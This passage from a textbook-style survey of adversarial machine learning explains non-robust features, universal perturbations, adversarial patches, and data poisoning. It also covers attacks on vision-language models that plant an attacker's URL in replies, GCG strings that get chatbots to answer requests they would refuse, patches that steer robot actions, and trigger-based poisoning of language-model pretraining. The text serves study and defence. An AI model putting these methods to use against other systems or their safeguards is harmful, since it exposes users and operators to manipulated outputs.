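where p is the accuracy, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33. To double the distance, the model would have to cut its error rate from one in a hundred to fewer than two in a million. Three quite different networks all came close to this limit.

Photographs and handwritten digits do not lie evenly on a sphere, and for them the limit is much looser. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of handwritten digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry did not force them to be that close. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, can also move errors farther away even as the error rate rises. In Ilyas and colleagues'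 experiments on CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8% but raised accuracy under attack from zero to 70.9%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that concentration alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

### Predictive features that people do not use

According to Ilyas and colleagues, many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do help to predict the class. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image x, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

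average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

average of [min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can make it misleading with a small change to the input. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

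To show that such features exist, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They picked a wrong class for each training image and used projected gradient descent to alter the image until the network assigned it to that class. The L2 budget was 0.5, which is about 2 units out of 255 per colour value, so the images looked almost unchanged. They then relabelled each image with that class, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

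In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so they labeled every dog "frog" and every frog "horse". They repeated both versions on a subset of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
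| Altered, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. In the second version, a network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to call dogs frogs and scored close to zero. The new network can only have learned to recognise real frogs from the faint changes that had pushed other images towards "frog". Those changes would not have helped with ordinary photographs if they had exploited only quirks of the first network.

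In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until both produced nearly the same values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% under attack, while ordinary training on the originals gave zero under attack. The data therefore contribute to the vulnerability, as do the architecture and the training method.

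### Objections to the relabelling experiment

The altered images might contain weak traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on ten features he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the randomly relabelled images, so these traces explain part of that result. On the "next class" images it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The "next class" images are therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

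Eric Wallace suggested that the second network was copying the first, a process called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. If it copies the first one's features instead, and these features work on ordinary images, then their original claim holds.

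Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that other adversarial examples contain no useful features. His attack pushes an image towards the wrong class on one network while keeping it correct on ten others. It succeeded on that one network 98.6% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network got 2.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% when he used standard projected gradient descent.

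He also trained a network on 10,000 nearly uniform black or white images, 10% of them with the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. This is evidence from a deep network for Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and said they had never claimed that useful features cause all adversarial examples.

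### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold. For "cat", it contains every possible image to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 90%. To sample from it, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 90%.

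They then estimate in how many dimensions the samples vary, mainly with the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. If one variance is 1 and the other two are 0.01, the ratio is about 1.04, because the samples lie almost on a line.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Natural images of a single class have a participation ratio of about 10, while an ordinary network's perceptual manifold has a ratio of about 3,060. On ImageNet, the ratios are about 20 for natural images and more than 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for the network. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the ratio was more than 135,000 both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension,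 so the researchers call this gap between human and machine perception "exponential misalignment".

One argument is that if the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog must be close to it. In a simplified mathematical model, the region is an ellipsoid placed at random among CIFAR-sized images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions, and about 50 if it has all 3,072.

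Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had perceptual manifolds that had fewer dimensions and were further from random images. Even the most robust networks' manifolds had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 250, some 25 times that of natural images. Samples from nearly all the manifolds looked like noise, but one network with 71% accuracy under attack produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Its participation ratios for those classes were between 80 and 140.

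This is a correlation, and the sampling method may account for part of it. Each search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a small change is enough, the samples remain almost pure noise, which varies in nearly all 3,072 dimensions. A fragile network would get a high participation ratio because it is fragile. The experiments also do not show that reducing the dimension directly would make a network robust, since none of these networks were trained to reduce it.

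### Which explanations are compatible

Several of these mechanisms can operate together. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes high dimension and local linearity as explanations that are not necessarily mutually exclusive. A linear boundary can also tilt, and some tilting can reduce test error. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments on 3s and 7s, test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation, where the boundary had already tilted well away from the simplest one. The directions in which it had tilted helped to predict the class, much like non-robust features.

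The explanations differ more on what would remove adversarial examples. If overfitting were the whole cause, better regularisation should be enough. If networks rely on useful but fragile features, a network that does not overfit will stay vulnerable unless its training discourages it from using those features. If the result for spheres held for photographs, only a lower error rate would help, but adversarial training makes networks more robust without lowering their error rate.

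Salvatore and colleagues consider non-robust features an incomplete explanation because the perceptual manifolds of robust networks shrink in most directions. A network that merely ignored a feature would accept any value of it, so its manifold would not shrink in that direction.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Gilmer and colleagues' bound implies that every imperfect model of the spheres has errors near most points. It doesn't imply that two models make the same errors, and neither do large perceptual manifolds. If networks overfit to different chance patterns in the training data, their errors should differ.

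Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first explanation of transfer, which was based on linearity. If two networks are nearly linear and have learned similar weights, the same changes to an input will fool both. Non-robust features provide a reason for this similarity. They are patterns in the data, so networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn them.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the "next class" images made with a ResNet-50 network. The better an architecture did on ordinary test images after this training, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. Nakkiran's examples fit the same pattern. A new network trained on them learned almost nothing useful, and they transferred to a separately trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples made with standard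 projected gradient descent.

Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network barely affected the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had protected with adversarial training. The training would have reduced that network's reliance on the features that the examples altered.

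## How can one pattern fool a model on many inputs?

So far the attacker has computed a separate change for each image. The attacker must run a new search every time and must have the image before the model receives it. A universal perturbation avoids both problems because the attacker computes one small change v in advance and adds it to any image.

In the earlier linear example with 10,000 inputs, the change was already universal for stop signs. It lowers the score by 1.0 whatever the image shows, so it flips any stop sign that scores below 1.0. In a deep network the slopes differ from one image to the next, and a change that works on one photograph might do nothing to another. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single faint change can still fool a deep network on most photographs. They look for a v that meets two conditions:

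‖v‖ ≤ ε, and label(x + v) ≠ label(x) for at least a chosen share of images x.

That share is called the fooling rate. It counts changed labels, so it includes images that the network had already got wrong.

### Building the perturbation one image at a time

The algorithm needs a sample of images and full access to the network:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x and add v to it. If the label has changed, move on to another image.
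3. If the label is still the same, find the smallest extra change that pushes x + v across the nearest boundary, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest permitted change, as in projected gradient descent.
5. After a pass through all the images, measure the fooling rate on them. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

Step 3 finds small changes using DeepFool, a method that Carlini and Wagner later outperformed. A change added for one image can stop the pattern from working on an earlier one, so a single pass through the images may not be enough.

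Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested the resulting perturbations on 50,000 other images. They set ε to 10 out of 255 under L-infinity, or to 2,000 under L2, each about 4% of the norm of a typical image. The L2 perturbations changed the labels of 82% to 90% of the test images, depending on the network. The table gives the L-infinity results, including those for perturbations computed on one network and tested on the other five.

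| Network used to compute v | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

Transfer rates were highest between similar architectures, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. But even between the two networks with the lowest rate, the pattern changed almost 40% of labels, and the attacker needed neither the test images nor the second network to make it.

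A universal perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the test images. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a later method that needs only a few images, which it uses to find the input directions that most strongly affect a network's internal features, and another that needs no images at all.

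### Why images share directions

The smallest change that takes an image to the decision boundary meets the boundary at a right angle. If the directions of these changes were unrelated from image to image, a change suited to one image would work no better than random noise on the others. The size of the random noise needed to fool the model grows with the square root of the number of values in each input, as in the earlier coin-tossing example. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that the noise would need an L2 norm of about 20,000 for most ImageNet images.

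A universal perturbation needs a budget of only 2,000, a tenth of the 20,000 that random noise needs, but this is still far larger than a change made for one image. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 input values, so the noise level implies that the nearest decision boundary is only about 20,000 / √150,000, or roughly 50, away. The universal budget is about 40 times that distance.

To see what the images have in common, the researchers computed the shortest direction from each of many images to CaffeNet's decision boundary. Most of these directions lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the image itself, so a small set of directions can be combined to approximate the rest. The researchers then drew a random change from the space spanned by the 100 most important directions and tested it on new images. With an L2 norm of 2,000, it fooled the network on nearly 38% of them, compared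 with 10% for a random change from the whole image space and 85% for the algorithm's perturbation.

The shared directions therefore account for part of the effect, and the search for the best one among them accounts for the rest. The shared space also helps explain why a few hundred images are enough, since they reveal most of the important directions. The experiment does not show why training produces such a space. One reason could be the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, because a faint pattern that helps predict a class would affect the model's output on many photographs.

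Having many classes also helps the attacker. In the linear example with two classes, the change that flips stop signs pushes speed-limit signs further into their own class, so it cannot fool the classifier on both. With 1,000 classes, a change that pushes images into one class makes the model misclassify images from the other 999. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that GoogLeNet assigned most of the perturbed images to a handful of classes, which nobody had chosen in advance. The researchers suspect that these classes occupy large regions of image space.

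A network has many universal perturbations. Running the algorithm on the same images in a different order gave a perturbation almost at right angles to the first. Having many makes the weakness harder to remove by retraining. The researchers retrained VGG-F on a mixture of clean images and images altered with ten universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round, it was 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement.

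### From a faint change to a visible patch

A universal perturbation alters every pixel, which is practical for someone who can edit the image file but not for someone standing in front of the camera. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be faint and limited its area instead. Their patch completely replaces a small part of the image and can use any colours. Many systems run without a person checking each input, so an attacker may not care whether the patch is visible. Defences built for faint changes may also fail to stop it.

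The attacker wants the patch p to produce a target class t on any image x, at any location l, and after any transformation s, such as a rotation or a change of scale. Brown and colleagues write A(p, x, l, s) for the image with the transformed patch pasted in, and search for

max over p of the average, over random x, l and s, of log P(t | A(p, x, l, s)).

Here P is the probability that the model gives to the target class, so this is the earlier targeted attack with an average in front. At each step, the attacker randomly samples images, positions, angles and sizes, pastes in the current patch and computes the loss. The attacker then uses the gradient to change only the patch's pixels, not the photographs.

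Expectation over transformation optimises the average result over random transformations. Athalye and colleagues introduced it to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles, including a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle. Suppose one patch gives the target class a probability of 0.99 when upright and 0.01 when tilted, while another gives it 0.6 in both positions. The search maximises the average logarithm of these probabilities, which is about −2.3 for the first patch and −0.5 for the second, so it selects the second. The resulting patch is reliable only within the range of transformations used in the search. Brown and colleagues printed a patch in their paper for readers to try, and advised them to keep it within 20 degrees of vertical.

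A printed pattern also has to fool the model after it has been printed and photographed. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor and feeding the result to the model. Lighting, bending and limited camera resolution can weaken the pattern's effect, so physical attacks generally need much stronger changes than digital ones. Stronger changes are easier for people to notice, and Wei and colleagues find that most designs compromise between effectiveness, stealth and robustness to changing conditions.

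### The toaster experiment

Brown and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. The VGG16 network labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker next to the banana, the network labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The researchers had computed this sticker with access to five ImageNet networks, including VGG16. To simulate an attacker without such access, they also optimised patches on four of the networks and tested them on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster. They tested each patch size on 400 random images, at random positions. The computed patches fooled the networks far more often than the toaster picture did, so the networks were responding to more than the presence of a toaster.

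The patch's success depended heavily on its size. A patch that has to produce a chosen class on an unknown model, in any scene and at any position, must be much larger than a change made for one image. An earlier attack by Su and colleagues changed the label of most 32 by 32 images by altering one pixel, or 0.1% of the area. The printed patch had some success against Demitasse, a phone app that the researchers had not used to compute the patch, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The researchers had not adjusted the patch's colours for printing, which may also have weakened it.

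Brown and colleagues think that the attack exploits how image classification is set up. A photograph may contain several objects, but the network has to give a single label, so it learns to find the most prominent one. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. If this is right, a program that labels each object separately should call the patch a toaster and still recognise the banana, but they did not test that prediction.

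A patch can be made to resemble an ordinary picture. The researchers limited how far the patch could depart from a chosen image and made a version that looks like a tie-dye peace sign, which remained largely effective. People might notice such a sticker without suspecting its purpose. The attacker can also share the file online for others to print, because the patch does not depend on a particular scene. Earlier physical attacks, such as eyeglass frames made for one wearer, could not be shared this way.

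### Universal phrases for text

The text counterpart of a patch is a short phrase that causes errors when an attacker adds it to many different inputs. The attacker typically replaces one word of the phrase at a time and keeps the replacements that increase the average loss over many sample texts. Researchers call such phrases universal triggers, but unlike backdoor triggers, they work without anyone having planted a response to them in the model. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists several studies of them, along with universal attacks on systems that transcribe speech or recognise speakers. A later method, GCG, finds a string of text that makes a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse. The same string can work on other chatbots, and Liu and Lao (2026) describe it in *VisInject* as the textual analogue of universal attacks on images.

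### Disrupting a reply and dictating it

When an attack makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster, the attacker gets the chosen mistake, but an attack on a model that replies in sentences can change the reply without producing anything the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao argue that the success rates of 60% to 80% in many studies of vision-language models mix replies that only changed with replies that gave the attacker the intended result, and they measured the two separately.

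In this scenario, a user uploads a picture and asks an ordinary question about it. The attacker controls only the pixels and wants the reply to include a particular phrase, such as "visit www.example.com". The attack first computes an image that pushes several models towards the phrase whichever of 60 questions the user asks, so "universal" here refers to the questions. Because this image looks nothing like a photograph, a second stage passes it through a separate, already trained network. The network converts it into faint noise that the attacker can add to any picture, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255.

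Liu and Lao tested seven phrases on seven pictures and four small open models, and compared 6,615 replies with those to the clean pictures. A program that measures overlap in wording counted 66.4% of the replies as changed. A language model used as a judge rated 46.6% as substantially or completely changed. Only 50 replies (0.76%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and only two contained the phrase or something very close to it.

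The 66.4% averages two extremes. Three of the models changed their wording in at least 98.6% of cases. The fourth, BLIP-2, never did, even though the attacker had used it to compute the image. BLIP-2 shrinks the picture and compresses it into 32 internal vectors before the language part of the model receives it, which may remove the noise. Liu and Lao suggest that the second stage of the attack may also discard whatever would have affected BLIP-2. They did not test these explanations separately.

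In most successful cases, the picture already contained something similar. In one, the user asked for all the text in a screenshot of Python code, but the model described a web browser and printed the attacker's address. In another, the phrase was "tell me your card number" and the picture was a shipping bill. The reply invented an account number and a bank name but did not mention a card number.

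In this experiment, a high rate of changed replies was weak evidence that an attacker could control what they said. Universal images may still be able to dictate replies more often than these results suggest. The noise came from a network trained for a different purpose, and Liu and Lao believe that the noise keeps the general topic of the phrase but loses the exact words. They cite earlier work in which a universal image, used directly, got models to break their safety rules in up to 81% of tests.

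Ai and colleagues used their HardPatch attack to compare universal and single-image patches. For the universal version, they ranked the squares of the image by their average effect over the whole test set and optimised one set of squares for all the images and questions. This took more queries than making a separate patch for each image, and the replies were less similar to the attacker's target text. The researchers attribute this to the sensitive squares being in different places in different images. They fitted the universal patch to the same images they tested it on, so it could do worse on new images.

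Larger patches work better here too. Ai and colleagues divided each picture into 49 squares and scored the reply's similarity to the target text, with 1 as the maximum. With patches made for single images, altering one square gave scores of 0.63 to 0.68 on one set of photographs, and altering four squares, about 8% of the picture, gave 0.80 to 0.88. The clean pictures scored between 0.39 and 0.51, so a score well above zero does not by itself mean that the attack has worked.

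### A patch for infrared cameras

Infrared cameras record heat, so the colours of a printed sticker do little against them. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, designed a patch to attack vision-language models adapted to infrared images. The patch is a set of curved lines on a five-by-five grid, a shape simple enough to cut out of cooling material and to stay visible in a blurry thermal image.

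The search does not use gradients, but it needs the internal features that the model computes from each image, which few commercial services reveal. It starts with 50 candidate grids and improves them over 100 generations by mutating and recombining them. Each candidate's score is an average over random changes in angle, size, brightness and sensor noise, as in expectation over transformation. Hu and colleagues also bend the patch at random to imitate folds in clothing. The search favours patches that move the features of people away from their usual range, and any wrong answer counts as a success.

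The researchers digitally pasted the patch onto people in 300 infrared images, making each side a quarter of the person's height. OpenAI's CLIP failed to recognise 94.3% of the people, compared with 61.7% for OpenCLIP, 48.0% for EVA-CLIP and 34.3% for Meta-CLIP. In each case, the patch had been optimised on the model under test. Three older designs, adapted to the same task, caused failure rates of between 17.7% and 34.0%. For models that describe images or answer questions about them, the patch lowered the quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-5, by about 15 to 23 points out of 100.

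Transfer to other models was much weaker. A patch optimised on OpenAI's CLIP worked on 14.5% of images against OpenCLIP, 14.0% against EVA-CLIP and 51.2% against Meta-CLIP. Hu and colleagues report an average of 43.5% for this patch, but that includes OpenAI's CLIP. The average for the other three models is 26.5%.

In the physical test, a person wore cooling strips at 24 °C on an inner garment. An outer garment hid the strips, but they were clearly visible in infrared. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of video frames indoors, at 6.2 to 11 metres, and in 74.0% outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 metres. Neighbouring frames of one video are very similar, so these percentages are less certain than if they came from several hundred separate trials.

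### Patches and objects that affect robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Here, too, an attack may simply make the robot fail or make it do something the attacker has chosen. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

Their patch looks like an ordinary picture. They make it with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. They add some noise to a harmless picture and let the generator remove it in 200 steps. At each step they also nudge the picture towards one that makes the robot choose the target action, such as staying still, while keeping it close to what the generator would have produced on its own. They optimise one patch over many camera frames and instructions. An attacker without access to gradients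 can estimate the nudges from the robot's outputs, using 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 in total.

The table shows how often two models failed simulated tasks. "Ordinary patch" means that the scene contained a harmless picture that the researchers had not optimised.

| Condition | OpenVLA: failed runs | π0-FAST: failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary patch | 39.5% | 20.8% |
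| Optimised patch, outputs only | 86.0% | 100% |
| Optimised patch, with gradients | 100% | 100% |

An unfamiliar picture alone thus raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points. Han and colleagues measured control as the share of steps at which OpenVLA took the target action. It was 82.0% for the patch made with gradients and 67.3% for the one made from outputs alone, compared with 25.0% without a patch. The patch made with gradients made every task fail, but about a fifth of the robot's steps were still outside the attacker's control. The researchers did not report this measure for the ordinary patch, so some of the increase could come from the presence of any picture.

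The failure rate also depended on the size of the patch. In gradient-based attacks on one group of tasks, patches covering 1% of the image or less had a modest effect. The failure rate was 77% when the patch covered 2% of the image and 99% when it covered 5%. Results varied most between repeated runs at sizes of 2% to 3%.

In a physical test, a robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the researchers placed a printed patch in the camera's view, continued when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. The patch works much like the trigger of a backdoor, although nobody has tampered with the model.

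Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a textured ball with a radius of 3 cm instead of a flat patch, and aimed only at disruption. They had no gradients, so they estimated one. They raised or lowered every colour value in the texture at random, ran the task with this change and with its opposite, and adjusted the texture according to the difference in results. Each update took only two evaluations. The search rewarded failed tasks, large deviations from the normal path and jerky movements.

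On 13 simulated tasks, the ball reduced the average success rates of the models Pi0 and RDT by 31 to 40 percentage points. In cluttered scenes with changing light, Pi0's success rate fell from 35.4% to 1.9% and RDT's from 33.5% to 2.1%. When only one camera could see the ball, the drop was 14 to 19 points. A ball with a radius of 5 cm did less harm than the 3 cm ball because it often extended beyond the edge of the camera's view.

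Yang and colleagues' baseline scenes contained no ball, so an unfamiliar object on the table could account for part of the drop. That part seems small, because in another experiment a ball whose texture they had optimised only to cause jerky movements lowered success by 8 to 12 points, far less than the full attack. On a real two-armed robot, across five tasks, the fully optimised ball reduced Pi0's success rate from 60.2% to 28.4% and RDT's from 43.2% to 17.6%.

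## How does poisoned data change what a model learns?

Data poisoning without a trigger causes errors on ordinary inputs, so the attacker does not need to do anything after the victim trains on the altered data.

### One poison and a moving boundary

A classifier can average the training points of each class and assign a new point to the class with the nearer average. If class A has training points at 0, 1 and 2, and class B has them at 7, 8 and 9, the averages are 1 and 8, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 4.5. The classifier assigns a new point at 5 to class B.

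Now an attacker adds one point at 20 with the label B. The average of class B rises to (7 + 8 + 9 + 20) / 4 = 11, and the boundary moves to 6. The classifier now assigns the point at 5 to class A. It still classifies the poison and all six clean training points correctly, so a developer who checks only the training data will notice nothing. With three poisons at 20, the average of class B is 14 and the boundary moves to 7.5, which puts the clean point at 7 on the wrong side.

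The attacker can also work backwards from the error they want. With a single poison at position p, the boundary is at 3.5 + p/8. To make the model assign the point at 5 to class A, the attacker needs a boundary above 5, so any p above 12 works.

### A search inside a search

The attacker chooses the poisons P knowing that the victim will then train on them together with the clean data D:

min over P of attack loss(θ*), where θ* = the θ that minimises training loss(θ, D + P).

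The attacker searches for poisoned data that minimizes the attack loss, which is low when the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. This is a bilevel problem because evaluating each candidate dataset requires solving a second optimization problem, training the victim's model.

The nearest-average classifier is trained with a simple formula. Moving the poison by one unit moves the boundary by an eighth of a unit, so the attacker knows exactly what each change will do. But a deep network reaches its final weights through many thousands of small steps, each of which depends on the one before. To find out how one pixel of a poison affects the final weights, the attacker would have to work backwards through all of these steps, and repeat the process after every change to the poisons.

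In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) consider this infeasible for deep networks. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, follows only a few training steps at a time and averages over 24 networks, but they calculate that it still takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. Practical attacks on deep networks therefore replace the inner search with something that takes less computation.

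### Label flipping and support vector machines

The simplest availability attack is label flipping, in which the attacker changes some labels but not the inputs. If the attacker relabels the point at 0 in the example from A to B, the boundary falls from 4.5 to 3.75. Relabelling the point at 2 instead moves the boundary to 3.5, so the effect depends on which labels the attacker flips. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that cause the most errors in a support vector machine (SVM).

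Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, optimised the input of a mislabelled training example. The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the label of the other class and changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that would most increase the SVM's loss on a separate set of examples. The attacker retrains the SVM after each step to compute the next direction.

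This is possible because an SVM's boundary depends only on the training points closest to it or on the wrong side of it, and the boundary shifts smoothly as one of those points moves. The attacker can so calculate the effect of a small move, much like the eighth of a unit above. For a linear SVM, the loss can keep growing as the poison moves further away, so the researchers limited how far it could move.

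"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tested an attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, with 100 clean training images. Adding one randomly chosen, mislabelled digit gave an error rate of 2% to 5%. Optimising that digit's pixels raised the error rate to 15% to 20%. The optimisation straightened the lower part of a 7 labelled "1" until it resembled a 1.

These figures come from example runs, and results varied widely between runs because the datasets were small. The attacker also knew all the training data. Biggio and colleagues call this generally unrealistic, but suggest a real attacker could use similar data instead.

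### Unlearnable examples

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unlearnable Examples* that such attacks had lowered the accuracy of deep networks only slightly. They wanted a much larger effect, so that people could protect photographs they post online by first adding faint noise to them. A company that collected the photographs without permission would then be unable to learn anything from them.

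An adversarial example raises a model's loss, whereas this noise lowers it:

min over θ of the average of [min over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

To compute the noise, the researchers alternate between training a network for a few steps and using projected gradient descent to change each image so that the network's loss on it falls. They stop when the network makes almost no errors.

An image with a very low loss has little influence on training. With the usual loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is that class's probability minus 1. In the earlier example, the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.13, so the slope was −0.87. If the noise raises that probability to 0.99, the slope is only −0.01, and the image hardly changes the weights.

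Huang and colleagues added noise to every CIFAR-10 training image, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 19.9% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.8% after training on the originals. They computed the noise using a ResNet-18, but it also reduced the accuracy of three other architectures to between 18.9% and 29.0%.

A second version uses the same noise for all images of a class. The network learns to recognise the noise instead of the objects. Its accuracy on clean images was 16.4%. Even random noise had this effect when every image of a class shared it, but only in the later stages of training, so a developer could avoid the effect by stopping early.

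The noise protects only the images that carry it. A network trained on a dataset in which 80% of the images had been individually altered reached 86.9% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 84.3% when trained on the other 20% alone. The altered images therefore taught the network little, but they did not stop it from learning from the rest. The method is a weak availability attack unless the attacker controls nearly all the data, and is better suited to a person protecting their own photographs.

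In a face recognition test, 50 of 10,575 people had altered training photographs. The network recognised those 50 in 16% of their clean photographs and everyone else in 86%. However, a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person still worked well on the 50, because it had learned how to compare faces by training on the other people's photographs.

Adversarial training also weakens the protection. Huang and colleagues found that it brought accuracy back to 79%, even with slightly stronger noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that an altered image has a low loss, but small further changes can still raise the loss considerably. Adversarial training looks for those changes, so the network has something to learn from again. The paper proposes using noise that keeps the loss low even after an adversarial change.

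### How general damage grows with the poison rate

Developers of language models cannot check all of their training text, so it would be useful to know how much harm a given share of bad text does. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poison. The poison was simulated chats whose answers were either gibberish or French translations of English documents. The questions contained a trigger, as in a backdoor attack, but the researchers studied the damage to performance on clean text.

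They measured this damage with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. The damage is the relative increase compared with a model trained in the same way on clean text:

Δ = perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1.

An increase from 20 to 21 gives Δ = 0.05. The damage approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × rᵃ, where r is the share of poisoned tokens. The exponent a was not a whole number, and both a and C changed with model size and training stage.

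A simple calculation shows why this was surprising. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, its loss on clean data is θ² and its loss on poison is (θ − 1)². Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − r) × θ² + r × (θ − 1)²,

which is lowest at θ = r. The clean loss there is r², so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. Near the bottom of a valley the ground is almost flat, and a small shift in the parameters costs very little.

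Halder and colleagues proved that this holds much more generally. If the losses are analytic (a strict form of smoothness) and clean training reaches a proper minimum, only whole-number powers of r can appear, and the leading one is normally the square. A fractional exponent therefore means that one of these assumptions fails. Stopping training before it reaches the minimum only adds a term proportional to r, so that alone does not explain a fractional exponent.

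Their explanation combines limited training time with an uneven speed of learning. Some combinations of parameters settle quickly and others extremely slowly. Longer training lets the model learn more from the clean data in the slow directions, but it also gives the poison more influence there. If the remaining clean error shrinks with training time T as T^−β and the influence of the poison grows as T^γ, the two effects balance at a time that depends on r. At that time, the exponent is

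a = 2β / (β + γ).

For example, a is 1.5 when β = 3 and γ = 1. The formula gives a power law only if the learning speeds have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extremely slow directions are fairly common.

The researchers derived fractional exponents exactly for a simplified regression model, and simulations matched them. The exponent also depends on how much data there is per parameter. In one case it was 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with limited data, where a single poisoned example can outweigh the few clean examples that determine a parameter. With an exponent of 0.5, reducing the poison to a hundredth would reduce the damage only to a tenth.

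The link to language models is more tentative. Halder and colleagues found signs of a heavy tail in a model with 168 million parameters, but they had to assume that training ends near the balance point. They also used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies and warn that the power law may not hold at very low rates. Using their curves to estimate the harm from a few bad documents is therefore risky.

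### Feature collision

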